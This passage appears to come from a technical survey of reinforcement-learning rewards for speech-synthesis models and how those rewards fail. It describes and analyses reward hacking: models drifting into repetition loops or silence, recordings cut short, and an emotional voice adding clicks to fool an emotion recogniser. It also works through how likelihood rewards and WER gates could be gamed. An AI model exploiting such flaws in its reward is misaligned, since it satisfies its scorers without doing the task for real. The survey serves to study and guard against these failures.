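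In the paper's headline result, the Chinese-trained model's error rate on difficult sentences fell by more than half, from 13.72% to 6.53%. That comparison uses plain random sampling. With the sampler CosyVoice 2 normally uses, which avoids repetition, the error rate fell by 22%, from 8.16% to 6.36%, which is still a good result for 1,000 training texts.

It is less clear whether the speech sounds better. Predicted MOS rose from 3.12 to 3.27 on the same sentences, but the team ran no listening test. The team found no consistent link between uncertainty and misplaced pauses, so a reward based on certainty gives the model little guidance on where to pause. On the difficult sentences, the trained model's uncertainty about its next token fell to 39% of its earlier level. With uncertainty that low, the model may well read every sentence in much the same way, but nobody has published pitch measurements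 that would show whether it does.

### Five rewards at Tencent

In *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*, Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) put timing directly into the reward, which was the sum of five terms. They worked at Tencent with Llasa, the model family behind the Korean call-centre voice.

| Term | How a recording earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 1 minus the error rate in Whisper's transcript | 1.0 |
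| Speaker similarity | Cosine similarity to the reference voice | 1.0 |
| Length | 1 if the speaking rate is close enough to the reference speaker's, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | A penalty if average token uncertainty exceeds a target taken from good samples | 1.0 |
| Pauses | 1 if the pauses match an approved pattern, otherwise 0 | 1.0 |

The length term uses the reference speaker's rate, which doesn't change when the model slows down. The paper doesn't give its accepted range, but suppose it is 0.8 to 1.25 times the reference rate, and the reference speaker says five characters a second. A 20-character sentence may then last from 3.2 to 5 seconds. At 5.1 seconds, it loses the whole 0.1, as much as it would lose for ten percentage points of character errors. Slowing down within the range brings no penalty, so a model could still drift toward the slowest accepted rate.

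Before training, the language model DeepSeek-R1 proposed several plausible pause patterns for each text, with four grades of pause in Chinese and two levels of phrasing in English. During training, a set of rules converts the silences found from Whisper's timestamps into the same symbols, and a recording earns the point only if its pattern matches one of the proposals. A recording with one misplaced pause therefore scores the same as one with five, and if no candidate in a group matches, the term is the same for all of them.

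The entropy term partly conflicts with Gao's diversity reward. Tencent penalises uncertainty because it can produce erratic prosody, while Alibaba rewards variety because speech without it can sound mechanical. Tencent's penalty stops once uncertainty reaches the level of good samples, which limits the conflict. Within a GRPO group, though, one term could still reward an unusual reading that the other penalises.

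Tencent's team added the rewards one after another and had ten people rate 100 randomly chosen recordings for naturalness.

| Rewards | Chinese CER | Chinese MOS | English WER | English MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | 3.68 | 2.97% | 3.57 |
| Intelligibility and similarity | 1.31% | 3.77 | 2.66% | 3.69 |
| Length added | 1.23% | 3.81 | 2.48% | 3.75 |
| Entropy added | 1.12% | 4.01 | 2.25% | 3.90 |
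| Pauses added | 1.10% | 4.25 | 2.12% | 4.12 |

The pause reward raised the Chinese rating by 0.24 while the error rate barely changed. The length term added 0.04 in Chinese and 0.06 in English. With ten raters, gains this small could easily be chance, and no confidence intervals were published. The term's low weight may explain the small gains, or the earlier rewards may already have removed most of the badly timed recordings. Each row of the table adds a term to those in the row above, so the table can't show what any term would do alone.

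Zhong and colleagues at Tencent found that rewarding only intelligibility and speaker similarity made Llasa sound slightly more natural. Shin and colleagues had combined similarity with recognition scores in the same model family, and their model often failed to stop speaking. The Tencent result makes it harder to blame similarity itself for that failure. Pitch may still have become flatter, since Zhong and colleagues did not measure this and their timing rewards would not detect it.

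### Scoring each pause and locating each error

The pause reward in M5-TTS gives partial credit, based on the share of gaps between characters that have an acceptable length. Li and colleagues use software to find where each character starts and ends in the audio. An ordinary gap must not exceed a maximum. A gap at a punctuation mark must fall between a minimum and a maximum, so skipping the pause at a comma also counts as a fault.

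Suppose a sentence has twelve characters and one comma, with eleven gaps between the characters. If the model pauses in the middle of a word and pauses too long at the comma, the other nine gaps pass and the score is 9/11, or 0.82. Under Tencent's rule, the same recording would probably score zero.

The limits are fixed, so they can't drift with the group, but the score covers only the gaps. If the model stretches every vowel to twice its length without adding silence, all the gaps pass and the score stays at 1. The score would have detected most of the problem with the slow Cantonese voice, where silence made up about six of the eight extra seconds, but it would have missed the other two seconds.

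For recognition errors, M5-TTS calculates a separate advantage for each character:

character advantage = (group mean of edits − own edits) / group standard deviation

M5-TTS trains on groups of eight recordings. If one recording gets the fifth character wrong and the other seven get it right, the faulty one receives a value of about −2.6 at that character and the others about +0.4. Training halves these values and adds them to the advantage from speaker similarity and pauses, in which the pause part also has half weight.

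Earlier characters share the blame because a mistake may have begun before it became audible, and their share falls to about 37% of its previous value with each step back. Credit does not spread backwards. Li and colleagues give an example with four characters, where the third has an advantage of −1. After halving, the four characters receive −0.07, −0.18, −0.5 and 0.

A dropped character has no sound to penalise, so the penalty goes to a boundary after it or to the point where the model ends the recording. Penalising the ending is correct if the speech broke off early. The team did not test whether correcting errors locally protects good intonation elsewhere in the sentence.

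Other teams have tried similar corrections. *LoCA* (2026) marks individual frames as faulty, including frames of abnormal silence, and makes the adjustments add up to zero over a recording. In *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward*, Wang and Sun (2025) use a speech recogniser's attention to get feedback on each word.

GRPO lowered the error rate of M5-TTS from 1.70% to 1.37% on a standard Chinese test, from 3.60% to 2.91% in English, and from 20.92% to 17.48% on difficult Chinese sentences. Similarity stayed the same or improved. Li and colleagues tested only the complete method, so their results don't show how much the local corrections contributed or whether the pause reward improved the pauses.

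The M5-TTS team's evidence on naturalness comes from VoiceJudge, an internal model trained on about 100,000 human preferences. VoiceJudge rated M5-TTS above MOSS-TTS-Nano, a rival small model, in 84.89% of 311 pairs, and in 86.50% when the team swapped the order. This is a clear win, but the test didn't compare M5-TTS before and after GRPO, so it can't show whether that training harmed the model's prosody. The team acknowledges that the finished model's voice can break, turn hoarse or cut out in highly expressive speech.

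## Likelihood as a fluency score: silence, repetition and held sounds

GOAT's reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a recording, so every extra token lowered it. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that bias toward short recordings. The average is the closest thing to a pure fluency reward, because it rises when a model of natural speech assigns higher probabilities to the sounds.

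Researchers first used it to grade speech. Maiti, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *SpeechLMScore*, turned recordings into tokens and averaged their log-probabilities under a language model trained on natural speech. For voice-conversion systems, which make one speaker sound like another, the score's correlation with listeners' ratings of each system was 0.86. For TTS systems from 2008 to 2016, it was only 0.49. Maiti and colleagues found that the score favours fluency over pitch, which counted for more in the ratings of those older systems. Training on such a score would probably do little to keep a voice lively. (The likelihood term that Shin and colleagues used for the Korean call-centre voice was probably a different quantity, Whisper's confidence in the text.)

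### A speech editor trained on likelihood

Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, use the average as a reward for editing recorded speech. A podcaster who said "Tuesday" but meant "Thursday" corrects the transcript, and the editing model generates new tokens for that stretch of the recording. It receives the new text and the speech on both sides of the gap. A frozen TTS model, Alibaba's CosyVoice 3, then scores the new tokens:

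likelihood reward = (1/n) × sum of log p(token | new text, speech before the gap, earlier tokens in the gap)

where n is the number of tokens in the gap. The frozen model does not receive the speech after the gap, so the reward covers how well the edit follows what came before, but not how well it joins what comes next.

The paper's justification is that raising this reward lowers the cross-entropy between the editor's output and the TTS model. Cross-entropy is the sum of the output's entropy, which measures its variety, and its KL divergence from the TTS model. Lowering the divergence keeps edits close to natural speech, as Ren, Yi and colleagues argue, but training can also raise the reward by reducing variety. Suppose the TTS model gives two good intonations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An editor that copies those proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.67. An editor that always uses the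 first intonation has a cross-entropy of 0.51, so it gets a higher reward.

Ren, Yi and colleagues warn that a model trained on likelihood alone "may converge to degenerate local optima", because high-probability tokens often belong to silence or simple repetitions. This is a prediction, since they report no run with likelihood as the only reward.

To prevent it, they add a reward of 1 − WER and a gate:

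reward = base + likelihood reward + (1 − WER), if WER is at most 20% and the edit's length is within 20% of the original's; otherwise 0

The base constant keeps the reward positive for recordings that pass. Without it, an accurate edit with an average log-probability of −1.20 would receive a reward of −0.20, less than a rejected edit. The paper doesn't give the constant's value.

### Why repetition can win

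Suppose varied, correct speech has a probability of 0.3 at every token, and a single repeated token has a probability of 0.9. Their average log-probabilities are −1.20 and −0.11 nats (natural-log units), so the repetition scores much higher on likelihood alone. If the recogniser finds none of the right words in the repetition and inserts no extra ones, the repetition's WER is 100%.

| Output | Likelihood reward | 1 − WER | Sum |
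|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, correct speech | −1.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| One repeated token | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Repetition still scores higher when the two terms have equal weight. The WER term would need a weight above about 1.1 to reverse the order, so in this example only the gate protects the model against repetition.

The gate may let silence through. The paper's evaluation computes WER over the whole edited sentence. If training does the same, replacing a two-word edit in a 20-word sentence with silence raises WER by only ten percentage points. Silence of the right length would pass both tests and earn 0.79 before the base, against −0.20 for the correct edit. The WER term would need a weight of about 11 for the correct edit to score higher.

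These numbers are invented, and CosyVoice 3 may give silence a much lower probability, because the text it receives has a word at that point. But averaging reduces the effect of a low probability. If the first silent token has a probability of 0.001 and the next 49 have 0.9, the average log-probability is −0.24, still far better than −1.20.

Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found the same dilution in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, which tests whether likelihood reflects an abrupt change of speaker, mood or background. The log-probability drops briefly after the change, but averaging over the whole recording largely hides the drop. Their alternatives, which include scoring only the half-second after the change, raised the correlation with listeners' ratings from 0.64 to 0.80. A short window would make the start of a loop easier to detect, but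 the rest of the loop would still score well.

The editing results don't settle how much the likelihood reward helps, because Ren, Yi and colleagues compare the editor before and after GRPO with all the rewards together, and never train it with one removed.

| Type of edit (basic test) | WER before | WER after | Listener rating before | Listener rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 4.70% | 4.50% | 3.92 | 4.08 |
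| Deletion | 7.38% | 6.91% | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Substitution | 4.40% | 4.13% | 3.94 | 4.05 |

The paper credits the likelihood reward for the better ratings, which came from eight people and 90 recordings. But the gate and the WER reward could have produced the same gains by removing garbled edits. The training run lasted only 400 steps, so it is also a weak test of whether the safeguards would hold over longer training.

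### From repeated tokens to a steady sound

Repeating a token usually lengthens a sound. *UNIT-DSR* (2024) presents a system for reconstructing impaired speech that uses one token, or unit, for every 20 milliseconds, and describes controlling a sound's duration by changing how many times its unit repeats. Fifty repetitions would last a second and could produce a held vowel, a hiss or silence, depending on the unit.

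Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodecSlime* that codecs with a fixed frame rate waste many tokens on long vowels and silences, because the sound barely changes from one frame to the next. Merging such frames would make long runs of identical tokens rarer in the training data, and probably less likely under a model trained on it. *FlexiCodec* (2025) reports that its codec often merges the frames of a long vowel, such as the one in "dark", into one token.

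A held sound can still vary in pitch. *Speaking Style Conversion in the Waveform Domain Using Discrete Self-Supervised Units* (2022) predicts pitch separately from the units, so a vowel made of one repeated unit can rise and fall. In a model like Llasa, whose single stream of tokens also determines pitch, a long run of one token is more likely to come out as a level tone. The speech editor falls between the two, since its tokens carry coarse prosody and a separate decoder fills in the acoustic detail.

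Some speech language models collapse runs of repeated tokens before computing probabilities, so that 20, 20, 20, 16, 17, 17 becomes 20, 16, 17. A model then can't raise its likelihood score by holding a single token, although it can still do so by alternating between two. When Maiti and colleagues kept the repeats, the correlation between likelihood and listeners' ratings of individual recordings rose from 0.54 to 0.58, presumably because durations carry information about quality. Keeping the repeats makes likelihood a slightly better measure of existing speech but also makes it riskier to use as a training target.

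### Loops in text and speech models

Text researchers ran into this problem years earlier. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue passages from the web. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability, which is low for predictable text. They also counted how often the text ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times.

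| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at every step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, keeping 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random choice among the likeliest tokens (nucleus sampling) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search looks for a continuation with a high total probability. In one example, it repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. When beam search kept 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt, much as GOAT's recordings broke off early.

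Holtzman and colleagues found that a language model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats, even if its words are chosen at random, so loops reinforce themselves. They suggest that human text keeps returning to less predictable words because people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a better language model won't remove the problem, because the most probable text still won't be the most humanlike.

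Their experiment changed only how GPT-2 chose its words, not its training. A likelihood reward is arguably riskier because it changes the model itself, so random sampling offers less protection. However, Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as translation, where the input limits the output. TTS also has an input text, which should make loops harder to start.

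That protection fails when the text repeats. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, gave six TTS models sentences that repeat a phrase at least six times, along with control sentences of the same length without back-to-back repeats. The models got 94.3% of the controls exactly right, but only 18.2% of the repetitive sentences. They looped, stopped early or said the phrase the wrong number of times. These failures didn't involve a reward, so a loop after reinforcement learning is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. The developer has to check whether the model looped on the same text before reinforcement learning.

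Conversational models, which have no script, loop more readily. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested models that listen and speak at the same time. In replays of recorded conversations lasting up to an hour, Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. When the team inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the model said it more often afterward, and more insertions made the effect stronger.

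The same team gives an example of likelihood rewarding nonsense. A stretch of Moshi's output containing "then a a a a a then a a a" had a perplexity of 4.5 under GPT-2, while a readable greeting, in which Moshi asked what was up and mentioned its mother, had a perplexity of 68.9. Two newer language models ranked them in the same order. Moshi's own uncertainty about its next word was very high during the nonsense and close to zero during the greeting, so a reward for Moshi's confidence would probably have penalised the nonsense. But rewarding a model's own confidence would not prevent loops that the model can easily predict.

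### Filtering out repetition

Spoken language models continue a recording without text to read. In 2021, Lakhotia and colleagues noticed that such models sometimes repeated meaningless phrases and that the transcripts had extremely low perplexity. They introduced auto-BLEU, the share of a sentence's adjacent word pairs that also occur elsewhere in it. "I know I know I know" scores 100% because all five of its word pairs recur, while "The train leaves at ten" scores zero.

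Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues built this check into training in *Align-SLM* (2024). The speech model TWIST produced several continuations of each spoken prompt, Whisper transcribed them, and the language model Mistral 7B computed each transcript's perplexity. For DPO, the team marked the continuation with the highest perplexity as worse, and the one with the lowest as better if its auto-BLEU was below a threshold.

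This rule keeps repetitive speech from being chosen as a good example, but rarely selects it as a bad one, because repetitive speech has low perplexity. A second version used Mistral to rate from 1 to 5 how likely and meaningful each continuation was, and treated any continuation above the auto-BLEU threshold as a bad example regardless of its rating.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on perplexity | Trained on Mistral's ratings |
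|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript perplexity | 114.9 | 52.1 | 100.5 |
| Auto-BLEU | 2.80 | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| Correct story endings | 69.7% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o's rating of continuations (1 to 5) | 1.82 | 1.85 | 2.06 |

Training on perplexity cut perplexity by more than half without increasing repetition, so the repetition filter may well have worked. But the continuations barely became more meaningful, and the model got slightly worse at picking the right ending for a story. Lin and colleagues think that perplexity overemphasises grammar. Filtering out loops removes the most obvious failure but doesn't broaden the target. Training a larger TWIST model with Mistral's ratings and progressively stricter thresholds did make its speech more meaningful to human listeners, whose average rating rose from 3.48 to 3.73.

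Later work controls repetition in other ways. *GSLM2* (2026) adjusts the randomness of each model's sampling to match the level of repetition in real speech before comparing transcript perplexities. This makes the test fairer, because a model can't score better simply by repeating itself more, but it doesn't provide a training reward.

Kim and colleagues penalised recently used words while the model was speaking. That penalty alone makes silence relatively more probable, so they also raised the probability of all words. The models could still stay silent for long periods, so the team added a correction that gradually makes silence less likely when nobody is talking. These changes, together with a repair to the models' memory, cut repetition to zero in Moshi and 2.5% in PersonaPlex. Prolonged silence still occurred in 47.5% of PersonaPlex runs, down from 85%. Developers who block repetition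 should therefore also check for silence.

*Beyond Speech Captions* (2026) avoids looping speech by scoring a recording that the model can't change. Its model writes an instruction about speaking style, and a frozen TTS model computes the average log-probability of a real recording given that instruction. A useful instruction makes the recording more predictable. The instructions themselves can still be gamed, and the reward penalizes those that are too short, generic or repetitive.

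### No documented case of a held tone

No known publication reports a speech model learning to hold a tone because a fluency reward favoured it. The arithmetic shows how this could happen, and the codec research shows that a repeated token can produce a steady sound, but neither shows that training would lead a model to do it.

The closest documented case is GOAT, a method from Liu, Fang and colleagues, but its reward hacking cut recordings short.

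The evidence for silence is stronger, though it comes from rewards other than likelihood. *SteerDuplex* (2026) describes a conversational model that could earn credit for handling interruptions well by never speaking. The team fixed this by giving credit only if the model had been speaking before the interruption. In separate tests, training only for fast replies left 25 of 96 outputs empty, and training only on audio quality left 41 empty. Training on a combination of rewards left four empty.

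Held tones may be missing from the literature partly because nobody has run the obvious experiment, which is to train a TTS model on average likelihood alone, with a weak KL penalty and no gate, and track the longest run of identical tokens, the share of silence and the spread of F0. Measuring F0 is necessary because a long run of one token could be silence or a vowel with moving pitch rather than a held tone.

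## An emotional voice that learned clicks and harsh consonants

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that when they trained the speech model CosyVoice 2 with an emotion recogniser's score as the reward, it learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". These sounds raised the score, but naturalness and pronunciation got worse.

The team attributes this partly to the training method, differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), from Alibaba's speech lab. GRPO uses a reward model only to compare finished recordings, while DiffRO also calculates how each token should change to raise the score.

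### How the reward reaches the tokens

Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, built their reward model from the speech recogniser SenseVoice. They replaced the layers that take in audio with a layer that takes in speech tokens, so scoring doesn't require a decoder. They also added outputs for emotion, sound quality, age and gender, and trained the model on more than 13,000 hours of speech. Existing models supplied the labels, with emotion2vec_plus_large supplying the emotions. The emotion reward is

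emotion reward = log P(requested emotion | speech tokens)

A second reward, the log-probability of the correct text given the tokens, is meant to protect pronunciation.

To raise these rewards directly, training needs to know how a small change in the TTS model would change the score. Drawing a token gets in the way, because the result is one token or another with nothing in between. DiffRO gets around this with a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a weight:

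weight of a token = exp((log p + g) / τ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Here p is the token's probability, g is random noise drawn separately for each token, and τ is a temperature. The TTS model draws the token with the largest weight. In Gao and colleagues' version, the reward model receives only that token, but the gradient calculation uses the weights, which change smoothly with the TTS model's probabilities. The gradient then passes from the score back through the weights to the TTS model's parameters.

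Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, of which C decodes into a click, and the recogniser mistakes clicks for anger. With τ at 1 and noise of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, one position might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Weight | Reward gained per unit of weight | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.5 | +0.07 |
| C (click) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.0 | +0.06 |

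The push is the token's weight multiplied by the difference between its gain and the weighted average gain, 0.38. The model drew B, so this recording has no click at this position. Training still makes C more likely, because the gradient shows that C would have raised the score.

GRPO could reinforce token C only after sampling it, and every other token in that recording would share the credit. A group of eight recordings gives GRPO eight scores, whereas DiffRO gets a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position. DiffRO can therefore find ways to raise the score much faster, including ways that work only because the recogniser is wrong, since the gradient tracks the recogniser's output rather than the emotion in the speech.

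*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes a similar trade-off. Passing gradients back from a reward model avoids the noise of sampled methods but risks producing images that score high but are of lower quality.

Gao and colleagues provide the best comparison for speech. They trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO and with GRPO, using the same recognition reward. DiffRO cut the Chinese word error rate from 4.28% to 3.42%, and GRPO cut it to 3.71%. Speaker similarity, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 0.64 points with DiffRO and 0.38 with GRPO. DiffRO changed both measures more, but both methods lowered similarity by about the same amount for each point they reduced the error rate.

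GRPO broke down in longer training while DiffRO stayed stable, so precise gradients are not always the riskier choice. They are probably most dangerous when the reward model has large errors that training can exploit, and an emotion label leaves more room for error than a transcript. Wang and colleagues did not train an emotional voice with GRPO, so their claim that DiffRO's gradients made the problem worse is plausible but untested.

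### Earlier warning signs

One experiment in the DiffRO paper had already shown that a score calculated from tokens could fail to match the quality of the finished audio. Gao, Du and Zhang trained the model to produce speech with a predicted quality of 2 out of 5. The reward model's score fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the DNSMOS score of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The decoder had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the noise that the tokens were supposed to carry. Clicks are a more serious problem because the decoder doesn't remove them.

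The emotional version also learned to laugh, sob and breathe audibly. In one example, it laughed while reading a sentence about a new neighbourhood library. Laughter is a reasonable way to sound happy, but the same reward would favour any brief sound that the recogniser scores as strongly emotional, whether or not listeners hear it that way. That may be how the clicks arose.

Automatic tests did not detect this risk. When the instruction asked for sadness, DiffRO raised the share of Chinese recordings classified as sad from 52% to 76%. But the classifier, emotion2vec_plus_large, had also labelled the reward model's training data. If the reward model had copied one of the classifier's mistakes, speech that exploited that mistake would have counted as a success. The paper reports no listening test.

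In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier to test a larger model. When the text was unrelated to the requested emotion, DiffRO raised accuracy for "happy" from 64% to 98%. They warned that the emotion reward could harm pronunciation, and interpreted a slight loss of speaker similarity in their other DiffRO runs as a sign that "hacking" persisted.

### What listeners heard

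Wang and colleagues used 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one man, each labelled by hand as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. They compared the original CosyVoice 2 with three other versions: one fine-tuned on these recordings, one trained with DiffRO, and one trained with their own method, robust reward policy optimisation (RRPO). Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences, ten for each emotion, on a scale of 1 to 5.

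| Voice | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The DiffRO voice scored higher than the fine-tuned voice on emotion and lower on naturalness, as one would expect from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues call its naturalness "substantially lower", but the gap is only 0.11 and the intervals overlap. Chance could easily explain RRPO's 0.09 lead over plain fine-tuning in naturalness, but its 0.20 lead over DiffRO is harder to explain that way.

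The DiffRO ratings also have the widest intervals, which clicks could explain if they spoiled only some of the recordings. But the team publishes no count of clicks, no word error rates and no reward scores for the finished voices, so the only evidence linking the clicks to the reward is the team's own observation.

### A recogniser that is harder to mislead

RRPO trains the voice the same way DiffRO does but changes the reward model. The team fine-tunes the model's emotion recogniser on the 10,000 labelled recordings and adds three safeguards.

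The first, label smoothing, makes the recogniser less confident. Instead of aiming for 100% on the labelled emotion, it aims for

target = (1 − ε) × original label + ε / number of emotions

With ε at 0.1 and five emotions, the target is 92% for the labelled emotion and 2% for each of the others. According to the paper's formula, the reward is the negative of the same loss, so it too is highest at 92%. Leaving out the other two safeguards, and assuming the remaining probability is spread evenly, the rewards would be:

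| Probability of the requested emotion | Ordinary reward | Smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.65 |
| 92% | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −0.66 |

A click that raised the probability from 92% to 99.9% would now lower the reward, but one that raised it from 60% to 92% would still increase the reward.

Next comes energy-adaptive mixup. The team takes a stretch of one recording, adjusts its loudness and lays it over part of another, covering at most half of it. The training loss becomes

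loss = (1 − λ) × loss for the main recording's emotion + λ × loss for the added one's

where λ depends on the length and energy of the added stretch. If λ is 0.1, the main recording's emotion has nine times the weight of the other. The recogniser should learn that a short or quiet sound deserves only a small change in its judgement. That would limit the value of a click, although the added sounds are emotional speech, not clicks.

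The last safeguard is adversarial training. For each example, the team finds the direction in the recogniser's internal representation that most increases its loss, shifts the representation a fixed distance that way, and trains the recogniser to identify the emotion correctly despite the shift. There is good reason to try this, since *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) cites a case in which small disturbances raised a recogniser's error rate from 16% to 48%. But a small disturbance in the audio may shift the internal representation further than the distance covered in training.

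Wang and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time and measured how often the recogniser named the right emotion on three public datasets.

| Recogniser | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Chinese) | ESD (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO's reward model | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing added | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| Mixup added | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training added | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

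Mixup helped on all three datasets, while adversarial training helped on one and slightly hurt on the other two. The English result is encouraging because the fine-tuning data was entirely Mandarin.

The contribution of label smoothing is less clear. The 66.0% in the top row is the same figure Gao, Du and Zhang reported for their original reward model, so that version had probably not seen the 10,000 human labels. If so, the second row combines the effects of the labels and the smoothing. The team also tested the three safeguards only together when training a voice, so an ordinary recogniser fine-tuned on the same labels might have prevented the clicks too.

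### Has the shortcut gone?

None of the safeguards is specific to clicks, which is a strength. A penalty for clicks would have stopped only the shortcut the team already knew about, while a recogniser that relies less on brief sounds and tiny differences may also resist shortcuts that nobody has heard yet.

However, the accuracy tests use human recordings. A voice in training can produce sounds that no human recording contains, and the tests don't measure how well the recogniser judges those sounds. Even on human speech, it gets 45% of the MER2023 recordings wrong.

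The recogniser also stays fixed while the voice trains, so the voice can exploit any remaining errors throughout training. In the work on the slow Cantonese voice, researchers dealt with a similar problem by retraining the reward model on the voice's latest output. Wang and colleagues do not do this, and their published objective contains only the emotion reward, with no pronunciation term or KL penalty.

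A KL penalty might only delay the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in image models the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards.

RRPO probably reduces the reward for the known shortcut, but there is no evidence that it removes shortcuts in general. One test is to keep training the voice well beyond the published version and have listeners rate it at regular intervals. If naturalness fell while the reward kept rising, the recogniser would still have an exploitable error.

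Later systems rely less on a single emotion score. Xiang and colleagues still use DiffRO in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, but they list no emotion reward. They also leave instruction-following examples out of the first phase of reinforcement learning, because the basic rewards don't measure whether the voice follows an instruction. *Post-Training Zero-Shot TTS for Fine-Grained Emotion and Duration Control via Natural Language* (2026) uses GRPO and rewards the words and the speaker's voice as well as emotion.

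### HPRO: a conflict between words and emotion

Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *HPRO* (hierarchical progressive reward optimisation) that a more reliable recogniser does not solve the underlying problem. The problem, in their view, is that the same speech tokens carry both words and emotion, so a change that makes a syllable angrier can also damage its consonant. They add that one emotion score for a whole sentence gives little information about which of its many frames should change.

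The reward model translates the speech tokens into two streams, one for content and one for style. Speech recognition trains the content stream, which has 1,296 possible codes, and emotion recognition trains the style stream, which has only 64. Training adds rewards in three stages. The first stage compares each frame with a human recording, the second checks the words and how the emotion changes from word to word, and the third scores the emotion of the whole sentence.

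The team built HPRO on CosyVoice 2 and tested the effect of removing some of the rewards. Emotion similarity here is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of emotion.

| Rewards used | WER | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.02% | 0.672 |
| No frame rewards or word-level emotion (simulated DiffRO) | 4.35% | 0.662 |
| No emotion rewards | 3.80% | 0.637 |
| No content rewards | 13.61% | 0.584 |

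Without content rewards, the error rate rose from 5.42% in the fine-tuned starting model to 13.61%, and emotion similarity fell from 0.641 to 0.584. Nie and colleagues see the higher error rate as proof that emotion and content conflict. But if the two simply competed, emotion similarity should have risen as the words got worse. Since both got worse, the result looks more like the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, in which training raises the reward model's scores without producing better emotional speech.

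However, the similarity score may itself be at fault. *The False Resonance* (2026), by Tsai, Lin and colleagues, tested such scores on sets of three clips by one speaker: a reference, a clip with the same emotion but different words, and a clip with the same words but a different emotion. The large version of emotion2vec, which also supplies HPRO's emotion labels, rated the clip with the right emotion as closer to the reference in 50.1% of cases, no better than guessing. Garbled words could therefore lower the emotion score even if the emotion were right. In a later paper by Tsai, Lin and others, *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), emotion2vec agreed with listeners on 65.5% of comparisons, against 75.0% for a model trained on human judgements.

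HPRO's results also don't show that separating the streams protects the words. The version without content rewards used the separated reward model, yet its error rate rose sharply. The content reward protected the words. The TTS model still produces a single stream of tokens, so the gradients for words and emotion combine again there. The simulated DiffRO also used the separated streams, so its higher error rate reflects the missing frame and word rewards. Nie and colleagues neither measured whether the gradients pointed in opposite directions nor trained a version with an unseparated reward model.

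The complete method cut CosyVoice 2's error rate from 5.45% to 4.02%. Eighteen listeners also rated its speech slightly higher for naturalness (4.17 against 4.09) and emotion (3.65 against 3.53), but those gaps are small compared with the spread of the ratings.

The two diagnoses are compatible. Giving words and emotion separate tokens would not stop a recogniser from mistaking a click for anger, and even a perfect emotion recogniser need not lower its score for a missing consonant. RRPO addresses the first problem and HPRO mainly the second. HPRO's labels come from an automatic emotion recogniser, so it can inherit that recogniser's mistakes.

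Emotion can also conflict with speaker similarity. *FlexiVoice* (2026) found that emotional speech scored lower on similarity because the speaker encoder also responded to pitch and emotion, so it switched to a looser check that the voice still belonged to the same person. Ren and colleagues set the whole reward for their role-play model to zero when the character error rate exceeds a limit, to prevent what they call "expressive gibberish". That rule would not catch a click between two clearly spoken words.

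## Training on predicted listener ratings

An emotion recogniser scores only one quality of a voice. A predicted MOS looks like a better target because listeners' ratings should reflect everything they notice about a recording.

Choi, Jung and colleagues were early to train a voice this way, in *Learning to Maximize Speech Quality Directly Using MOS Prediction for Neural Text-to-Speech* (2020). Their predictor learned from 20,580 recordings that 267 listeners had rated in a 2018 contest for voice-conversion systems. It scores each frame of a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and averages the scores. When training the predictor, the team assumed that each frame had the same rating as the whole recording.

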